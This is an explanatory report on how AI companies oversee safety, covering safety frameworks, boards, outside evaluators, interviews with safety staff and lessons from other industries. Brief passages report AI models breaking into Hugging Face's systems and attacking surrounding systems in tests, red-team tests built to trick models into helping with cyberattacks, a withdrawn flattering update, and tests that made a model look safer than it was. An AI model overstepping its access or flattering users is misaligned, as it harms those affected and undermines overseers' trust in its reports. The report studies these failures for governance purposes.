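| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Rival launches and an investment round | Safety staff | Amodei | Short delay for tests, then launch |
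| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Launch planned for October | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI; individual not named | Not released |
| Anthropic's next model, 2026 | Rivals a few months behind | No specific objection reported | Anthropic, announced by Amodei | Training delayed by at least six weeks |

The public usually learned of weakened oversight from a leak or a former employee, and often still doesn't know which executive made the decision. But when a company held back a launch, a named leader usually explained why. This difference probably reflects who had a reason to make each decision public, so it doesn't show that named leaders make safer decisions than anonymous ones.

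Counting the cases would be misleading for a similar reason. Suppose that staff at one company raise 100 warnings and managers overrule 20 of them. Five of the overruled warnings leak, and the company announces four of the 80 it heeds, so the public sees five failures and four acts of restraint. At a second company, managers overrule 60 of 100 warnings, but employees are more afraid to talk, so again only five leak. If this company also announces four of the warnings it heeds, the public sees the same totals, although its managers overrule warnings three times as often.

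The cases also differ too much to count equally. Delaying one chatbot by a week is a smaller step than cancelling another, and an overruled warning may have been wrong.

Even evaluators who work inside a company can't yet publish everything they find. In 2026, METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying how fast its AI was improving. Mother Jones found that Anthropic then removed the most important evidence from their published report, saying it could help competitors.

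## What companies' safety rules and boards can enforce

Companies publish their safety frameworks, so anyone can compare versions to see what a company promised and when it changed those promises. Outsiders need leaks or court cases to learn how a company made a launch decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a framework, an idea that METR introduced in 2023. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and they restrain a launch only if someone inside the company or on its board is able and willing to enforce them.

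### Who can stop a release and who can change the rule

The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as revised in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google DeepMind's position on rivals comes from an earlier version of its framework, in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
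|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop | High capability without adequate safeguards stops release; Critical capability also stops development | Two scenarios, both of which depend on what competitors are doing | A model at a "Critical Capability Level" without an acceptable safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee; the board can reverse the decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and the Trust | Internal company bodies |
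| Who may change the rule | The same leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The board, after consulting the Trust | The company |
| If a rival releases first | May lower its safeguards, on conditions | Makes no promise to meet its own recommendations for the industry alone | May make its protections depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable.

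OpenAI's chief executive can decide that a model satisfies its safety framework and also approve changes to that framework. Anthropic's chief executive needs the board's agreement to change its safety rules. Google DeepMind gives outsiders less information. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis published on Substack, is positive about the stricter security requirements in the April 2026 revision but describes its new governance section as thin and its accountability to outsiders as limited.

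### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Under the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards for a kind of risk if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm.

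OpenAI defends the clause allowing weaker safeguards on the grounds that safeguards on one model achieve less when people can get the same dangerous help from another. Critics thought the clause would encourage companies to compete by loosening their safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Fortune that "competitive pressure—not safety" governs its decisions (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). The same article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower than that, since it does not allow a release without any safeguards.

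Even so, the least careful developer could set the minimum standard. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 40%. OpenAI could stay more protective than the rival by blocking only slightly more than 40%. The condition about overall risk should rule out so large a drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether the added risk is meaningful. The rival's release makes it easier to argue that the added risk isn't meaningful, and it also puts OpenAI under commercial pressure to launch.

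OpenAI's promise to announce any change makes the clause hard to use quietly. The company didn't invoke it when it rated its first model Critical in September 2026, and relied on that model's own safeguards instead. But the Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI made no commitment to tell the public about that step.

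### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons, cybersecurity and model autonomy (AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* reproduces the text). A model would reach the Critical threshold for persuasion only if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests, according to the definition that thezvi discusses in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion.

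In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks, saying it did not meet the criteria. A tracked risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI argued that many problems of AI persuasion require society-wide solutions, and that it would handle the rest by banning political manipulation in its usage rules and monitoring for misuse after release.

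Goldman and Kahn found experts divided. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and for people in authoritarian states. An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and its harms are less clear-cut than those of a biological weapon.

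The difficulty of testing is now a weaker defence of OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its framework. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion in 19 models, and iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's decision. OpenAI has a better argument that the harm is too small, since a shift of a few points in opinion is far less severe than the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that its framework covers.

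That argument leaves out most commercial persuasion, such as a chatbot steering readers towards sponsored books. The old category would not have caught this either, because such steering does nobody severe harm. But without the category, OpenAI no longer had to measure persuasiveness before a launch, so it could more easily miss an increase between two versions of a model.

OpenAI has since listed harmful manipulation again, as one of four systemic risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The framework sets out tiers of increasing danger that can trigger new safeguards for the other three risks, but not for manipulation. OpenAI again argues that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing beforehand. The document's threshold for a severe disaster is also much lower, at more than 50 deaths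 or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

### The first test of the Critical rule

Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified the safeguards such a model needed. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

Astra was the first model to reach the Critical rating. OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. On 7 August it determined that Astra might be Critical. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), many Astra workloads then stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, while some training and testing continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that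 the company was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and, in the same announcement, declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. The model came out on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

The prospect of a Critical rating led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, limit who could use its most advanced hacking abilities, and train it to refuse more requests. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with prohibited cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, built from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the surrounding systems in 56% of trials when its normal safeguards were off, while Astra never did.

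But the framework sets no numerical threshold for judging these results. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, had complained that nobody could tell what level of assurance would be enough. OpenAI could release a model that refused 91.5% of such requests, and an outsider could not tell whether a refusal rate of 80% would have blocked the release. OpenAI also decides when a model has reached the Critical level, and it confirmed the rating only on the day it declared the safeguards adequate, so the strict halt was never clearly in force.

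A framework also needs people to carry it out. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic gives up a promise it might not keep

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy required Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put the measures in place in time.

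Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment with two lists: measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and more demanding measures that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which makes it hard to show that they are safe but doesn't prove that they are dangerous. Laboratory studies could settle the matter, but more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. Governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. No company could provide some of the protections Anthropic might need later on its own. The research organisation RAND, for instance, has judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". And if careful developers paused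 while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, though Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

The company could have kept its old promise by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that any model would meet them. It said it rejected this option because it would defeat the purpose. This counts in its favour, since openly dropping a promise misleads people less than keeping it in name only.

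The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it must wait until it can too. Neither rule applies to a close race in which at least one rival is careless. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes the fewest precautions when the race is close, which suggests that mandatory delays would matter most in the situation these rules leave out.

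*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by one of the people who developed the original idea with METR, defends the rewrite. An early aim was to make developers build protections urgently by forbidding them to train certain models until the protections were in place. Anthropic says that this worked, and that the old policy pushed it to develop better filters against biological weapons. It now hopes to get the same effect by publishing a "roadmap" of non-binding safety goals and grading its own progress. It acknowledges that such work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", which is the reason to doubt that it will keep to non-binding goals when business is bad. GovAI also raised the concern that other companies would copy the weaker commitments.

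In return, outsiders get more information. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. If its case relies on rivals being just as dangerous, it must also compare its models and protections with theirs.

Later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the policy didn't require it, and in November it announced a training delay that the policy didn't require. In July it stopped promising to show the unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. Anthropic had presented these internal readers as a check, since staff who saw the full report could object if the public version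 hid too much.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

Companies' safety frameworks mostly leave decisions to executives, so the last check on commercial pressure is a body that can overrule or replace them. OpenAI's board had that power in November 2023. It governed the nonprofit that controlled the business, it chose its own members, and investors had no vote. On 17 November, four of its six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

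Altman's dismissal from OpenAI lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares, now in doubt, that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The directors had full legal authority and still lost, because a company whose staff have walked out is worth little to its investors and can do little for its mission. They had also explained themselves poorly, which made it easy for employees to side with Altman. Many employees trusted him more than a board they hardly knew, so greed needn't have been their main motive.

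The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the crisis for OpenAI, concluded that the directors removed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But a board also needs information it can trust to oversee safety. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

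### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when it became an independent committee of the board under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, set conditions for not opposing the change. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can't sit on the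 corporation's board but may attend its meetings and receive its safety information.

On paper, this is the strongest check on releases at any of the three companies. But the committee is less independent than it looks, because when the new structure began, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. The committee can demand reports from executives, but it has to know what to ask for.

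The committee isn't publicly known to have overruled OpenAI's leaders. That could mean it never needed to, executives drop plans they expect it to reject, or it rarely objects. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model now needs a safety review before each new stage of use, and that the committee may oversee the results. OpenAI credited its researchers, not the committee, with the finding that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release.

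### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Trust exercises power less directly, by electing some of the company's directors. Anthropic designed the arrangement so that these directors would eventually form a majority of the board. In 2025, for example, the trustees put Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, on the board. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and choose their own successors after consulting the company.

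Anthropic's trustees can refuse a release themselves only when the company justifies it largely by the risks that rivals already pose. Otherwise they would have to persuade the directors, who can replace the chief executive. The board must consult the trustees on changes to the safety policy but doesn't need their consent.

The trustees receive each risk report after the executives have approved it. In April 2026 Anthropic also guaranteed them regular briefings and let them request an outside review of a report and approve the reviewers. Outside reviews help with the problem Toner described, because trustees who doubt what executives tell them can have someone else check it. The public doesn't know whether the trustees have requested a review or ever blocked a release.

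When Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a safeguard in case the experiment failed, but it also limits how far the Trust can resist shareholders.

### Evaluators who work by permission

Outside evaluators can find what executives and directors miss, but they have no power to stop the company, which usually decides whether to give them access. OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing when the company thinks it is warranted and when it is "available and feasible". Anthropic promises a full outside review only if a model could greatly speed up AI research and the public report leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the risk. In February 2026 none of its models met those conditions, though Anthropic was running trial reviews.

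Anthropic sets good terms for its reviewers. They must have no financial interest in the company, should not depend on it and similar firms for their survival, and may publish criticism as long as they reveal no confidential information. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, but the board and the Trust can consider the report before the review is finished, so the review may come too late to affect a decision.

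AI companies have so far tended to give outside evaluators access after embarrassing incidents. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine internal records. The two groups revealed how large the attack had been, although they called their investigation "brief", KJZZ reported. On 12 September 2026 Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving evaluators wider access. Within weeks OpenAI had dismissed METR's main technical contact, for reasons the two sides dispute. The evaluators OpenAI admitted in November couldn't read the company's Slack messages.

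An evaluator that publishes a harsh report risks losing its access and being unable to find the next problem. But if it stays silent to keep that access, it is of little use to the public. Paying evaluators from a fund that the companies don't control would ease part of this conflict, but only a right of access that a company can't withdraw would remove it.

### Scoring the companies

Several groups grade companies on what they publish. One example is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI. The institute gathers public documents and companies' survey answers, then asks independent experts to grade the companies. In the December 2025 edition, eight experts used 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing.

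| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that far exceeds human abilities. The experts set the grades, rather than the institute, which readers may suspect of harshness because its president, Max Tegmark, has accused the companies of a "race to the bottom". The ranking is more informative than the letter grades, because a different panel could easily have drawn the line between a C and a B elsewhere. The grades predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's first Critical model.

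Scores like these partly measure how willing companies are to publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government. Eleven scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Because the scores were based on public documents, they can't show whether a company had poor security or had good security that it didn't describe.

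A safety policy cannot show whether a company carried out its tests well. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its first policy and found that it had finished one round of testing three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which could have made the model look safer than it was. Anthropic judged the danger minimal. The poor testing was more important than the missed deadline and harder to detect, but the public knows about both because the company chose to report them. Anthropic has since promised to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. That review will check whether staff followed the procedures, but it won't assess whether their decisions were safe.

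## Studies of safety staff and of other industries

A company can publish a good safety policy and still give the staff who carry it out too little time or authority. Some researchers have interviewed these staff at technology companies. Others have looked for lessons in spaceflight, aviation and banking, which have longer records of failure than AI.

### Influence without authority

Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). All worked on responsible AI, the industry's term for efforts to make AI systems fair, explainable and safe. Eleven did this as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone.

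They most often said that their employers judged them on work that brought in revenue. Those in product teams had to describe their results in terms of clicks, new users or lost customers, none of which measures whether a system treats people fairly. Companies usually acted only after bad publicity, so some staff won support by asking managers what would happen if the news organisation ProPublica found out.

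*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports similar problems, based on 25 interviews, mostly with people who did ethics work at large technology and consulting companies. Their coworkers generally agreed with their aims but resisted changes that would delay a launch. Most of the ethics staff could not order changes, so they relied on persuasion. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams "make a better product".

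An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost more than restricting it, but never saw evidence that strong. The company could measure lost engagement but could only predict the harm, so it left the product unchanged. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this neglect of what is hard to measure.

Persuasion also depends on knowing the right people, and frequent reorganisations broke up those relationships. The same intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects others had already tried.

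Objecting was risky because promotions depended on launches and product metrics. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel launches and to have no protection if they blamed him. Many participants thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups. The 2026 dispute over the safety staff OpenAI fired also involves fear of speaking up.

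Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop, where several groups proposed letting people at many levels veto an AI system. The groups wanted a veto that nobody could overrule on other grounds, which is stricter than a release gate controlled by the chief executive.

### What later studies found

Conditions have improved since those interviews, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies published up to August 2025. In the early studies, a company usually tested for unfair treatment only if an interested employee pushed for it. Studies since 2023 more often describe specialist staff and standard tests. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they felt that AI ethics had become more important.

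Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies put building and releasing products ahead of this work. That count may overstate the evidence, because researchers who ask about obstacles tend to hear about them, and different studies may have interviewed people at the same companies. More than 120 studies also found that staff lacked training, so commercial pressure can't explain every weak check. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which gives them knowledge of the industry but also a stake in its reputation.

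Most of this research concerns fairness and transparency. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) is closer to pre-deployment evaluation. It draws on interviews with 17 people in China about red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Testers usually started after the developers had finished, when a serious fault would be expensive to fix. One tester said that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win. The same person described a government project in which six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, so the pressure to pass a test doesn't come only from sales.

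An engineer at an e-commerce platform told Ren and colleagues that the company didn't want to be the least compliant on AI safety but would "aim to be the second least". The engineer thought regulators were unlikely to single the company out, and that being the safest would make the product worse for customers. Critics feared that OpenAI's clause on rivals would encourage similar reasoning.

Alessia Vlasceanu of the University of Manchester interviewed AI engineers and concluded that they understood the ethical risks, but that raising concerns harmed them professionally. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) uses public documents to argue that oversight at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft can lose influence while formally remaining in place. This is weaker evidence because Frimpong interviewed nobody and did not compare these companies with any that faced little competitive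 pressure.

### What small groups of volunteers can show

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many refused to be interviewed, often because they had signed confidentiality agreements or their company's lawyers had advised against it.

A sample of volunteers can't show how common a problem is. Suppose that 30 of 150 people, or 20%, have faced retaliation for raising a concern. If ten of them agree to talk, along with 15 of the other 120, then 40% of the people interviewed will have faced retaliation. The interviews could also understate the problem, because the people with the most to lose may be the least willing to talk.

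Small samples are better at finding problems and explaining how they arise. If one in ten people had experienced a problem, a random sample of 25 would include at least one of them about 93% of the time. The chance is lower when participants recommend one another, as they did in both early studies, because people who know each other often have similar experiences.

Ethics staff may also misjudge how the rest of the company sees them, so Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six replies are too few for a percentage, but they suggest that some ethics teams were even more isolated than they realised.

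Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 as concern about the technology grew. The letter shows that many insiders are worried, but not how often managers overrule them. AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees, is surveying staff with help from Coventry University. The survey doesn't compare companies, so it won't show which ones handle warnings better.

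### How small exceptions became normal

If everyone has stopped seeing a danger, there is no warning for managers to overrule. This can happen when people accept a small departure from a safety standard, nothing terrible follows, and after enough repetitions the departure seems normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, summarise Vaughan's main example, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and argue that AI companies are vulnerable to the same process.

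Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. After earlier flights, engineers found erosion on some of the seals and recorded it openly. But each shuttle had returned safely, and they gradually began to treat the erosion as an acceptable risk.

On the night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its boosters, warned that the booster seals could fail in the cold. NASA had already postponed the launch several times. The engineers had to show that flying was unsafe, and they couldn't, though NASA should have had to show that it was safe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

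In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch were competent, followed their procedures and believed it was safe. Part of their mistake was to treat the earlier successful flights as proof of safety. This was the shuttle programme's 25th flight, and even if every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would have been a 38% chance that the first 24 would all succeed.

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind such failures and apply each to AI companies.

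| Mechanism | In an earlier disaster | In AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Challenger: engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe | People who urge caution must win the argument against those who want speed |
| False assurance from past success | Challenger: each safe flight made the next approval easier | Good test scores and uneventful releases count as evidence of safety |
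| Structural secrecy, when the way an organisation divides its work keeps information from those who need it | Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979: operators handled odd readings informally, so warnings didn't reach people who could act | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a launch |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018–19: Boeing employees did much of the regulator's safety work | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety rules |

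### Whether the comparison fits AI

There is some evidence for the parallel with NASA. When testers couldn't tell whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, OpenAI released it, so the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to wait. And when OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in April 2025, the previous version's milder flattery became the baseline. But that was a single step in one product, whereas NASA accepted damaged seals on flight after flight.

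AI companies can release several models in a month, so they could get used to a fault much faster than NASA did. Each model also differs from the last, which makes earlier successes even weaker evidence that the next one is safe. However, a company can withdraw a model quickly, whereas NASA couldn't call back a shuttle. Withdrawing a model helps when people notice the harm early and can undo it, but it would have done little for Hugging Face once OpenAI's models had broken into its systems.

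Engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, but nobody has an equally clear measure of whether an AI model will stay within its authority. Barkett and colleagues argue that this increases the danger, because people can't correct problems they can't see. The lack of an agreed standard also makes their theory harder to test, since critics and companies can dispute whether almost any decision to release a model is drift or normal practice.

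Boeing and the nuclear industry already had regulators, which grew too close to them. Leading AI companies developed with little independent oversight, so governments would have to create it rather than restore it. AI companies also employ many safety researchers and discuss these dangers more openly than NASA, Boeing or the nuclear regulator did at a similar stage. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that awareness is enough while the incentives stay the same.

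All three of the paper's historical cases ended in disaster. To learn how often drift leads to an accident, researchers would also have to study organisations that faced similar pressure and had no accidents. The paper concedes that its evidence from AI companies fits ordinary learning as well as it fits normalisation.

It proposes to tell them apart by checking whether a company changes its safety rules in response to new evidence about safety, as a learning company should, or in response to competitors, as a drifting one should. The record so far is mixed. OpenAI's clause on rivals is explicitly about competition, but the company began rewriting its framework in August 2026 after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic gave both kinds of reason for its February 2026 rewrite. Timing alone probably won't distinguish learning from drifting, because companies release models so often that almost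 any rule change will come soon after a competitor's launch.

### Banks with stronger risk managers

Banking has enough companies and recorded losses to test statistically whether strong oversight generally reduces risk, which case studies can't show. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) did this in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, using an index of how strong and independent each US bank's risk managers were. The index included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee was, among other factors. For the first version of the study, in 2010, they collected the information by hand for the 74 largest listed bank holding companies.

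During the 2008 financial crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower tail risk, a measure of how far their shares fell on the worst days. Between 1995 and 2010, higher scores also tended to be followed by lower tail risk and higher profits relative to the bank's assets.

These results don't prove that risk managers made the banks safer. A cautious chief executive might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid risky loans, and the loans would then have been safer even without the officer. Or a bank that plans to take more risk might hire stronger risk managers first, which would make the managers look less effective than they are.

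In the 2010 version, Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for each bank's size, profitability and governance, and for how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance. They also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in culture, and adjusted for the possibility that risk influences oversight as well as the reverse. The link between oversight and risk remained, but these methods might not fully account for changes such as a new chief executive who makes a bank more cautious and strengthens its risk team at the same time.

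The study is encouraging for AI safety teams because the risk managers worked inside the banks, and banks with stronger risk managers were also more profitable. But a bank bears much of the loss from its own bad loans, whereas an AI company may lose little when its product harms someone else. Researchers cannot yet repeat the study on AI companies because too few have safety frameworks and there is no agreed measure of how close each has come to a disaster. An index like the one used in the study could also give a company credit for a safety officer whom executives routinely ignore.

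### Outside checks in aviation, medicine and accounting

Williams and Scurrell (2026), who have both tested models for OpenAI as outsiders, argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that internal evaluation can't be enough. A company gains from launching, so it has a reason to design tests that confirm a product is ready. Its testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who may not foresee how a child or a person with declining memory would understand a chatbot. Tests before launch also can't detect dependence that builds up over months. One of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed added that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to attack it in ways the developers have already prepared for.

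In aviation, a regulator must certify each new type of aircraft and keep checking its safety in service. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this oversight can fail. The plane's software could push its nose down on the basis of a single faulty sensor. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). When the FAA's own engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them.

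An AI regulator could end up in the same position, because most of the expertise is inside the companies. Barkett and colleagues recommend an independent investigator modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which publishes its findings in full. It would help the industry learn from accidents, but it wouldn't replace checks that a system must pass before release.

Medicine offers a closer parallel for harm that develops slowly. Drug companies must keep looking for side effects after approval, because trials can miss those that are rare or take years to appear. Regulators could require similar monitoring for emotional dependence on chatbots. Unlike approved drugs, however, chatbots change often, so researchers may discover that a version was harmful only after the company has replaced it. Medical regulation also hasn't ensured that AI tools are monitored. Williams and Scurrell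 cite research finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring them after release.

Financial auditing exists because managers have a reason to make their company's accounts look good. But the company pays its auditor, which may lose a client if it refuses to approve the accounts. The auditor has even more to lose if it sells the same client other services. Enron, an American energy company, paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting, and Andersen approved misleading accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. The US Congress tightened the rules on auditors in 2002. Williams and Scurrell want similar protections for AI, including regular changes of evaluator and independent checks on the quality of evaluators' work. They also warn that audits can become a ritual that produces documents but little assurance.

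Even an honest audit may not change anything. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody carried out. Financial auditors can measure a company against agreed accounting standards, and a listed company needs their opinion. AI evaluators mostly have neither advantage.

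## What happens when companies consult the public

Several companies have asked members of the public how an AI product should behave, through surveys, weekend discussions and a set of rules that the public helped to write. Companies can ignore this advice, just as they can ignore an auditor's. Whether these consultations add anything to safety oversight depends on who set the agenda, whether the company had to respond, and which product decision changed.

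In 1969 Sherry Arnstein ranked ways of involving citizens in US public planning on a ladder with eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials only try to persuade people. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people hear about plans, give their views or sit on a committee, but officials can disregard them. Arnstein called these three rungs tokenism. People share or hold the power to decide only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

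*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) applies the ladder to methods that AI companies use or know about, with surveys at the bottom and citizens' juries near the top. But even a citizens' jury has no power if the company can ignore its verdict.

### How a deliberative forum works

Since 2022, Meta has run deliberative forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In a deliberative forum, a representative sample of the public answers a survey, receives balanced information, discusses a question, and then answers the same survey again.

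The October 2023 forum asked what principles should guide how chatbots deal with users. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), the polling company YouGov surveyed about 16,300 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US. It invited 3,974 of those who were interested and put another 1,502 in a control group, which took both surveys but joined no discussions. 1,545 people attended.

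Participants received arguments for and against 38 proposals, which an advisory committee had vetted. Over a weekend, they talked in small video groups, where software managed the speaking queue and prompted quiet people to speak. They also questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another.

The control group helps separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of the week's news. If support for a proposal fell by ten points among participants and by three in the control group, the discussion probably accounts for seven of those ten points. But only 39% of the people invited to the forum came, while 74% of the control group finished the second survey, so the two groups may also have differed in how keen they were to take part.

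Chang and colleagues were too confident in concluding that their results, weighted by age, gender and education, apply to each country's general population. Only about 9% of the people YouGov surveyed took part, and the weighting can't correct the results if those people were more interested in AI or more patient with technology companies than the rest.

The table shows the share of participants in favour of some of the proposals, before and after the forum.

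| What chatbots should do | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| Use them if the user knows and can delete them | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
| Seem as human as possible without telling the user | 27% → 24% | 17% → 15% | 18% → 19% | 23% → 19% |
| Seem as human as possible if the user knows | 53% → 63% | 53% → 58% | 46% → 62% | 47% → 52% |
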